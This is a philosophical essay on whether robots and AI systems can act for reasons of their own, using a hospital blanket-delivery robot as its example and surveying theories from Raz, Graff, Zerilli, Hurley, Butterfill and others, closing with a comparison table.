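Suppose a doctor tells a nurse to take Mr Osei's blanket away and doesn't say why. She does it, and if the visitor asks why, she says the doctor told her to. But she can also explain why she follows his orders. He has seen Mr Osei's test results, doctors know more about fevers than she does, and following their orders usually helps patients recover. This resembles Joseph Raz's account of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz thought that an authority is normally legitimate when people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives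 than by relying on their own judgment. The nurse defers to the doctor about the blanket, but she still judges for herself whether to trust him. If he told her to remove every blanket on the ward in January, she would ask why, and if he admitted it was a prank, she would refuse.

A robot that carries out every order can say it acted "because she asked me to," but if asked why it does what she asks, it can only answer that its makers built it that way. That is a cause of its obedience rather than a reason for it, just as oversleeping is a cause of missing a lecture. To test whether a robot treats requests as reasons, researchers could have it receive the same order from a nurse, from a child playing with the nurse's tablet, and from a nurse who had obviously typed the wrong room number. If the robot questioned the second and third orders without having a rule for those cases, it would show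 some sensitivity to what makes a request worth following.

People don't always meet this standard either. A soldier doing a well-practiced drill may turn left at a shout before he thinks. If we asked him why he turned, "because the sergeant shouted" would be closer to a cause than a reason. But he can usually say something about why soldiers should obey sergeants, and he can decide to stop obeying them.

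### Rewards and evolution

A robot that learned by reinforcement might say that it brings blankets because it gets 10 points for each one. The points help explain its goal, but if the engineers switched off its learning before they sent it to the ward, it no longer gets any. It still goes to room 4 because of how the points shaped it in training. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* argues that reward shapes what a system does without necessarily becoming what it pursues. For a robot that doesn't pursue reward, "to get 10 points" would be false even as a report of its goal.

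A reward tends to capture a programmer's goal without the reason for it. Suppose a programmer wants a robot to deliver blankets because patients get cold. If the robot gets 10 points for every blanket it hands over, it may learn to give blankets to patients who are already too warm. Basing the points on whether the patient is more comfortable afterwards would capture more of the programmer's reason.

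Some people think that human reasons have a similar basis. The first essay in a forum series on valence describes a brain signal that keeps a thought going when the signal is positive and discards the thought when it is negative. The next essay, *Valence & Normativity*, calls valence the substance from which all normativity is built. If that were right, a robot with such a signal would have something very like the basis of our reasons. But a signal that keeps a thought going doesn't show that the thought is worth continuing. Quinn's man might have this kind of signal whenever he thought about turning on a radio.

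Evolution gave people their basic desires by a process about as blind as reinforcement learning. Our ancestors who disliked being cold were more likely to survive and have children, so we dislike it too. We put on a coat because we are cold, not in order to have descendants, and being cold is a good reason even though evolution produced our dislike of it. So the skeptic can't dismiss a robot's reasons merely because training produced its goals.

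Still, this history can make us wonder about our own values. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin suggested that if people had grown up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Sharon Street developed this worry in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). If evolution shaped our values without regard to any independent truth about what is good, a match between our values and that truth would be a remarkable coincidence. This is a problem for the view that we simply recognize value. Robots may be better off here because, unlike evolution, a programmer who rewards a robot for making patients comfortable is at least trying to aim it at something good.

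People's history gave them their desires, but they also have some way of assessing those desires. They can notice that they crave more sugar than is good for them, and eat less of it. They also feel cold without their coats. A robot whose goals came from rewards would need a similar way of assessing its goals now, and the rewards that produced those goals don't provide one.

### Values learned from human text

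A robot with a language model can give a better final answer than "because she asked me to" or "to get 10 points". It can say that being cold is miserable, especially for someone who is ill and can't get up to close the window. The model learned what is bad about being cold from the many people who have written about it, so the robot is passing on a reason that other people had first. Pierce might say that the reason depends on their feelings, although most of them were neither the robot's programmers nor its users.

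The robot's answer may not explain its goal. An order form may have caused the trip, and the language model may only have supplied a suitable sentence. But suppose that what the model learned does affect what the robot does. Suppose the robot offers a blanket to a shivering patient when nobody has ordered one, but asks a nurse to turn up the heating for a patient whose burns would make a blanket painful. It would then be treating the discomfort as what matters, and blankets as one way to relieve it.

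People who think we can recognize value without feeling it could reasonably say that this robot has a reason of its own. So could most Humeans, since the robot acts as though it wants patients to be comfortable. Korsgaard would ask whether it could question what it had learned, for instance by noticing that many old books recommend treatments that hurt patients for no benefit. Pierce would say that its reasons were still borrowed, however well it did on the ward. No experiment on its behavior could change her view, because she thinks it lacks an experience.

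Learning about a harm from other people doesn't make a person's reason any less their own. A male midwife will never give birth, and he knows how much it hurts mainly because women have told him. When he offers one of them pain relief, he does it because she is in pain. Pierce can reply that the midwife has felt other pains, which help him understand what the women tell him, and that the robot hasn't felt any. That difference may well leave the robot with a poorer understanding of labor. But the midwife can have a reason to relieve the pain without imagining it accurately. He does have to know that it is bad for her, and it is much less obvious that a robot could never learn that from being told.

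## Theories of acting for a reason, applied to machines

A robot might learn from people that being cold is bad for a patient, and act on what it learned. Whether it would be acting for a reason depends on what acting for a reason is. Graff sorts the main theories into two families, causal or dispositional theories and interpretative ones, and argues that neither lets us credit a black-box model with reasons. People can see such a model's inputs and outputs, but they can't follow what happens in between.

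Graff criticizes explainable AI, a field that develops tools for explaining models' outputs. People in the field often talk as if these tools revealed a model's own reasons. He has in mind classifiers, which sort cases into categories such as "high risk" and "low risk" without producing explanations of their own. Some of his objections may not apply to a talking robot, because it does explain its actions.

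### What makes a reason the nurse's own

On a causal or dispositional theory, "because he was cold" gives the nurse's reason for going to room 4 if states of hers produced the trip in the right way, and if those states include her taking his being cold to count in favor of going. The phrase "in the right way" excludes cases like Davidson's climber, whose thoughts unnerved him and so made him loosen his grip. A dispositional theory treats the states as standing tendencies. For example, a nurse who takes a patient's being cold to count in favor of bringing a blanket will also tend to look elsewhere for one if the cupboard is empty.

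On an interpretative theory, "because he was cold" explains the nurse's trip by showing what seemed good to her about going. Anscombe similarly asked what someone could see in a saucer of mud. We don't have to agree with the nurse that going was good, but we can misinterpret her. If she walks past three other shivering patients without a thought, "because he was cold" was probably the wrong interpretation.

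Lucie, the mortgage applicant with a credit score of 550, shows why Graff thinks black-box models fail on both counts. Suppose an explanation tool tells her that her late card payments lowered her score by 60 points. The late payments are a cause, but a causal theory also requires that the model take them to count against lending. A heavier bag of flour moves the needle of a kitchen scale further, but the scale doesn't take the weight to favor anything. Graff says only that it is unclear how the states of a black-box model could amount to such an attitude, not that they never could.

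On the interpretative side, Graff argues that anyone who gives a reason explanation must be able to accurately answer further questions about why the decision-maker thought the decision was a good one. Lucie might ask why a late payment in her early twenties should count against her now. A loan officer could reply that he thinks old habits last and that he doesn't want the bank to lose money, whereas the tool can only give her more numbers. The officer's answer makes sense to her because she can recognize his beliefs and concerns, even if she thinks he is wrong.

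Graff concludes that we should treat these tools' output as causal explanations. Calling it a reason could lead people to expect too much of the model and rely on it too heavily. If the bank told Lucie that late payments were the model's reason, she might send a letter explaining that she had been in the hospital at the time. A person who had turned her down for that reason would have to consider the letter, but the model has no input for it.

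### Zerilli and the intentional stance

Zerilli defends the way of talking that Graff attacks. He relies on Dennett's distinction between three ways of predicting what something will do. We can use physics, use knowledge of how the thing is designed, or treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett calls the last of these the intentional stance, and his favorite example is a chess computer. Nobody can predict its next move by tracing electrons through its circuits. But if we suppose that it wants to win and knows the rules, we can rank its 20 or 30 legal moves from best to worst and expect it to make one of the top few.

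Zerilli applies this to a neural network that uses 80 facts about a prisoner to predict whether he will reoffend. The facts play the role of beliefs about the prisoner, and the generalizations that the network learned in training play the role of background beliefs. Simplified, three of these might be:

- If the offense is above level 8 in seriousness and the prisoner is over 21, the risk is high. Otherwise it is low.
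- If the prisoner has more than a certain number of past episodes, the risk is high. Otherwise it is low.
- If the prisoner has behaved well, the risk is low. Otherwise it is high.

Anyone who knows these rules can predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offense at level 7 will get a low score. Zerilli holds that an explanation that tracks the system must also be short enough to understand, because we could predict a system perfectly by running a copy of it and still not understand its decisions.

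The rules don't settle every case, though. For a well-behaved 30-year-old with a first offense at level 9, one rule gives a high risk and the other two give a low one. Zerilli acknowledges that rules extracted from a network may hold only for particular decisions and may contradict one another. Someone who acts for reasons has to weigh them in cases like this, and a list of rules doesn't show how the network resolves the conflict or whether it does anything like weighing.

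An explanation can also predict a system's outputs without accurately describing how the system produces them. Zerilli cites a finding by Dressel and Farid that people can predict the scores of one widely used risk tool from a prisoner's age and number of previous convictions, although the tool uses 137 variables. "Because of his age and record" would then predict the scores well even if the tool had computed them from other variables. Zerilli accepts this, since he allows an explanation to be highly idealized as long as it predicts well. But predicting well is not enough to show which consideration the machine acted on.

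He also admits that the machine's desires are thin. The risk tool's goal is to assign risk scores, which he says is close to saying that its goal is to do what it does. A violent record matters to a judge because she wants to protect the public. The tool has nothing that corresponds to that desire, so it lacks the kind of recognizable concern that Graff asks for.

The two philosophers disagree less than they seem to. Zerilli claims only that something in machines plays a role similar to that of beliefs and desires when we interpret what they do, not that machines literally have beliefs and desires. Suppose the risk tool associates crime with Hispanic heritage, or with having a sibling who was convicted for union picketing. A prisoner who learns this can challenge his score in court, and his challenge is just as strong if the tool never treated his heritage as counting in favor of anything.

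### Reasons for the person in charge

Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith, the other defenders Graff names, start from the question of who is to blame. In one of their examples, hiring software ranks April, a Black woman, last because of her race and gender. If the personnel manager had done this himself, April could blame him. If the software makes the decision alone, there may be nobody to blame. Baum and colleagues think this is bad for future applicants, because people take more care when others can blame them. They also think it is unjust for April to have nobody to ask for an apology because, unlike a natural disaster, the software that harmed her was built and used by people.

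Blaming the developers often won't work, because many people contributed to the software and perhaps none of them could have foreseen this particular result. So Baum and colleagues want the software only to make recommendations and Herbert to make the decision. But it would be unfair to blame him for following a bad recommendation if he couldn't have known what was wrong with it, so they also want the software to give him reasons, which he can compare with his own when he would decide differently.

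This is a good argument for giving Herbert something to weigh, but a weaker one for saying that the software has reasons, even in the loose, functional sense that Baum and colleagues use. If the software ranked an applicant low because similar people had left quickly, Herbert needs to know that this pattern exists, which may be a normative reason not to hire her, and that it lowered her rank, which is a causal fact. Graff could accept both statements, and neither suggests that the software would reconsider if Herbert told it that she planned to stay.

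*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) defines a network's reasons more exactly. It treats each neuron as a reason that can support one or more propositions. Intervening on a network in line with these reasons changed its behavior as expected. Training a network to strengthen its reasons also made it more robust and fairer.

The method therefore passes a test of faithfulness that Zerilli's idealized explanations could fail. However, a neuron that counts in favor of the proposition that a picture shows a cat is more like evidence for a belief than a reason to do something. The interventions show that the neuron affects the output, which satisfies the causal part of a causal theory, but not that the network takes anything to *favor* its output.

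### From silent classifiers to talking robots

Graff's demand for answers to further questions counts mainly against systems that can't speak. A robot with a language model can tell a visitor why it matters that Mr Osei is cold, and what it would do if he had a fever. But its answers also have to be accurate, and fluency doesn't guarantee that. If someone asks the robot afterwards why it acted, the model runs again to produce an explanation, which may be no better informed than a bystander's guess. But if changing the stated consideration changes the robot's errand, as it changed the movements of some robot arms, then at least some of the answers are about what led the robot to act.

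The objection that black-box models have no recognizable concerns is also somewhat weaker for a robot that works on a ward all day, which has many more opportunities to show a concern than a classifier that gives one label at a time. If the robot brought blankets to most cold patients but asked for more heating for the one with burns, a concern for patients' comfort would make sense of its behaviour. An interpretative theorist could still deny that the robot has that concern, but would need some further ground, such as Pierce's view that a reason must rest on feeling.

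Speech does much less to answer the objection about attitudes, because a robot can copy the sentence "his being cold is a good reason to bring a blanket" as easily as any other. The robot's behavior helps more. Suppose that taking something to favor an action consists of tendencies, such as trying other means, dropping the plan when the supposed fact turns out to be false, and letting weightier facts override it. A network could have those tendencies even if people can't follow its inner workings, since nobody can follow a nurse's either. Anyone who thinks the attitude is more than a set of tendencies has to say what else it involves before we can tell whether robots lack it.

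Graff's worry about false expectations applies even more strongly to a robot that talks. A column of numbers gives Lucie little reason to think the bank's model will listen to her, but a robot that says "because he is cold" sounds like someone who would listen. Peters has a similar worry about machines that give reasons without regulating themselves to fit those reasons.

In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) extends the case against machine reasons from classifiers to language models and systems trained by reinforcement learning. She argues that these systems can't act intentionally because they have no mental states, whether having mental states requires being interpretable as a rational agent or having the right internal representations. She thinks future systems could be moral agents. Her argument relies partly on experimental results available by January 2025, so its conclusion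 may not hold for newer systems.

In his 2026 doctoral thesis, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff gives a broader argument that also doesn't depend on silence. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, he holds that AI systems have no moral reasons, now or in the foreseeable future, because they don't share our "form of life". According to Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff*, people can make moral choices because they belong to a community whose members learn from one another and hold one another responsible, and AI systems don't fully belong to that community.

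"Not fully" allows for partial cases. Nurses could correct the blanket robot, and it could learn from them, though Brandom's followers would ask whether anyone could hold it to what it says. Because the argument is about moral reasons, the robot might still have an ordinary reason to take the lift when the corridor is blocked, even if the argument succeeds.

Graff also doubts that AI systems can reliably behave as if they had moral reasons. He thinks they lack the skill of seeing what matters morally in a situation, and nobody has managed to write that skill down as rules. A nurse might notice that Mr Osei has pushed his blanket aside because his daughter has just put her own coat over him, and decide not to put it back. Graff allows that machines may do well enough in limited domains, and he has designed a logic to help them. It gives numerical weights to considerations and to the rules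 that connect them to actions, so that several weak reasons can add up. With invented weights, "he is cold" (3) and "he asked for a blanket" (2) would together outweigh "he has a fever" (4). On Graff's view, a robot using this logic could be useful on a ward without having any moral reasons.

### Hurley's islands of rationality

Both of Graff's families of theories fit a nurse who can say why she acted. Philosophers who study animals have developed less demanding accounts, because a chimpanzee can't explain its actions but seems to do more than react.

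In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley argues that an animal can act for reasons of its own without full conceptual abilities. Someone with a general concept of cold can apply it to soup, planets and next Tuesday's weather, and can combine it with other concepts to draw conclusions. An animal may be able to use a piece of information only when looking for food, or only when dealing with rivals. Hurley says that such an animal occupies "islands of practical rationality", and that it can still have reasons within an island if it meets two conditions.

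One condition for acting for a reason is that an agent's goals and perceptions combine flexibly, so that it pursues the same goal by different means as circumstances change. The other is that its actions can be mistaken by some standard. It can try something, fail and try again.

Classically conditioned behavior falls short of this. An animal learns to approach the place where food usually arrives, and it still approaches when researchers arrange for doing so to prevent the food from arriving. It therefore isn't approaching in order to get food. The behavior is not completely rigid, though, since rats approach less when the food has become associated with nausea.

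Researchers could try something similar with the blanket robot. Suppose an assistant starts bringing blankets to the bedside, but only if the robot waits there. A robot that always sets off for the cupboard when a patient is cold will never get a blanket. If it learns to wait, its movements depend on what they achieve, and researchers can see this without the robot explaining anything.

Hurley also responds to worries about black boxes. She cares whether we can make sense of what the whole animal does, and the structure of its brain needn't match the structure of its reasons. A tangled neural network wouldn't by itself threaten the animal's rationality. By the same reasoning, a tangled network inside a robot doesn't show that the robot has no reasons.

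But a robot wouldn't easily meet her conditions. She denies that acting intentionally is just a complex pattern of dispositions, and she still requires that a reason cause the action in the right way. The animals she describes also use information to meet their own needs, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent would be in a robot that delivers blankets.

### Acting because it is reasonable

Butterfill, in *Two kinds of purposive action*, thinks that people act in two ways. In the undemanding way, an action happens because it is in fact reasonable, whether or not the agent is aware of that. In the demanding way, it happens partly because the agent takes it to be reasonable.

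In one of Butterfill's examples, someone sees that the last bus is about to leave and starts running. The runner probably isn't thinking about reaching the bus in time or about the driver noticing and waiting, but the running still has a purpose, and there are good reasons for it. In another example, Ayesha surprises herself by kissing Tom to console him. She knows what the kiss is for, but she has to work out why it should console him, just as she would if someone else had kissed him. Once she has, she carries on kissing him, now partly because it makes sense to her.

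Butterfill uses a dispute between two groups of philosophers to explain the difference. Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. She likes lilies, and she also likes getting flowers of any kind. Mentalists think which of these facts is his reason depends on the belief he acted on, while Teleologists, such as Ruth Millikan, think it depends on the conditions under which actions like his work. On the Teleologist view, if earlier gifts of lilies succeeded because the recipients liked lilies, and that success is why he buys them now, then Sarah's liking lilies is his reason. Butterfill thinks each model is right about a different kind of action.

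On Millikan's version, the reasons of a robot that learns from rewards can depend on what it was rewarded for. Suppose the blanket robot earned its 10 points for every blanket it handed over. Its deliveries succeeded whenever somebody took the blanket, whether or not they were cold, so the fact that Mr Osei is cold isn't among its reasons. If the robot said "because he is cold", that would be false as an account of its reasons. If it instead earned points only when a patient was more comfortable afterwards, its deliveries usually succeeded *because* the patient had been cold. The fact that Mr Osei is cold could then be a reason for the trip, even if the robot couldn't talk.

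This makes reasons rather easy to acquire, so Butterfill doesn't think the Teleologist's model covers everything. When people act because they take an action to be reasonable, they usually know that they could explain themselves without reconstructing their reasons from outside, and this ability is a sign that they are acting this way. But a separate narrator has to reconstruct the reasons from outside, as Ayesha did at first. A robot whose words come before the movement and help to produce it is more like Ayesha after she has understood, though it might still treat "he is cold" as a signal to move rather than a reason to move.

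### Opportunities as reasons

In *Can affordances be reasons?*, Starzak and Schlicht (2023) also think that standard theories require too much thought. Even philosophers who regard reasons as facts usually say that an agent must explicitly endorse a fact for it to be the agent's reason. A soccer player who dribbles to the left of a defender doesn't explicitly endorse anything, yet she seems to act for a reason. And when people do cite their beliefs and desires to explain their actions, they may be confabulating.

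Starzak and Schlicht suggest that affordances could be reasons. An affordance is an opportunity for action that something offers a particular agent. Stairs offer a way up to a nurse but not to a robot on wheels. Like facts, affordances don't depend on what anyone thinks, and like reasons, they differ from one agent to another. A player could respond to a gap on a defender's left without first forming a belief about it. Starzak and Schlicht present this as a research program and acknowledge that on some definitions affordances wouldn't be facts.

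If they are right, a robot that steers through a gap between two trolleys might be responding to a reason that isn't in its trace. But an opportunity to do something isn't by itself a reason to do it. The man in Quinn's example has an opportunity to turn on a radio that is off, and that alone gives him no reason to. Starzak and Schlicht point out that the chance to ski in Austria is a reason to go there only for people who enjoy skiing. So the proposal may explain how an agent can respond to a reason without thinking about it, but we would still have to know what makes delivering blankets matter to the robot, as skiing matters to a skier.

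Hurley, Butterfill, and Starzak and Schlicht all allow that an agent can respond to reasons without speech. On their accounts, a robot's silence is not evidence that it lacks reasons. Giving it speech adds little to the case that it has reasons unless the words also help produce its actions.

### Reasons for a smoke detector

Watkins goes further, holding that there are normative reasons even for smoke detectors. This view poses a problem for theories that define normative reasons by the standards of good practical reasoning. A detector doesn't reason at all, so it's hard to see how those standards could explain why it should sound.

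None of this makes the detector act for a reason. A detector with a failing battery might go off just as smoke reaches it. There would be a reason for it to sound, but it would sound because of the battery.

Even when smoke does set off a smoke detector, the smoke only explains the noise, because the detector doesn't regard anything as counting in favor of an action. Starzak and Schlicht quote Dennett making a similar point about trees. There are reasons why trees spread their branches, but they aren't the trees' reasons. So Watkins can be right about every machine in a hospital without showing that any of them has a motivating reason.

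### Three robots compared

The table applies these theories to three robots. One is SHRDLU. Another moves silently while a separate narrator comments on what it does. The last is controlled by a policy, a model that selects its movements, and the considerations the robot states change those movements in ways that fit their meaning. Watkins's argument isn't in the table because it doesn't distinguish between the three robots.

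| Theory | SHRDLU | Robot with a separate narrator | Policy whose stated considerations change its movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal or dispositional | No. Its goals cause its movements, but it doesn't take anything to favor the stack. | Not because of the narrator, whose states cause only words. The silent controller would have to qualify by itself. | Possibly. The consideration helps cause the movement, but the robot must also take it to favor the movement. |
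| Interpretative | Barely. Each step makes sense in light of the next goal, but no concern makes sense of the stack. | Not on the strength of the narration. It makes the movement look good from a human standpoint, which may not be the robot's. | Possibly, if its answers to further questions are accurate and one concern makes sense of its behavior across many situations. |
| Intentional stance (Zerilli) | Yes, by analogy. Supposing that it wants the stack and knows where the blocks are predicts its moves. | Yes, by analogy, if beliefs and desires predict its movements. The narration helps only if it predicts them too. | Yes, by analogy, if the stated considerations predict its movements. |
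| Functional notion of a reason (Baum and colleagues) | Yes. A cube's bare top helped determine its choice, though its answers never mention this. | Yes, for whatever information determined the movement. The narrator may cite something else. | Yes. The stated consideration helps determine the movement. |
| Islands of rationality (Hurley) | Doubtful. It adapts its means to its goal, but the standards for success may be only Winograd's. | Depends on whether the silent controller adapts its means and corrects its mistakes. | Possibly, on the same conditions. The words are not required. |
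| Two kinds of purposive action (Butterfill) | Unreflective action at most. It has no awareness of reasons as reasons. | Unreflective action at most, unless the controller itself is aware of reasons. The narrator reconstructs them from outside. | Possibly action done for reasons, if it moves partly because it takes the consideration to be a reason. |
| Affordances as reasons (Starzak and Schlicht) | Doubtful. It has no body, and it works from a stored description of its blocks. | Possibly. The controller could respond to opportunities that the narrator never mentions. | Possibly, including opportunities that its words leave out. Something must still make them matter to it. |
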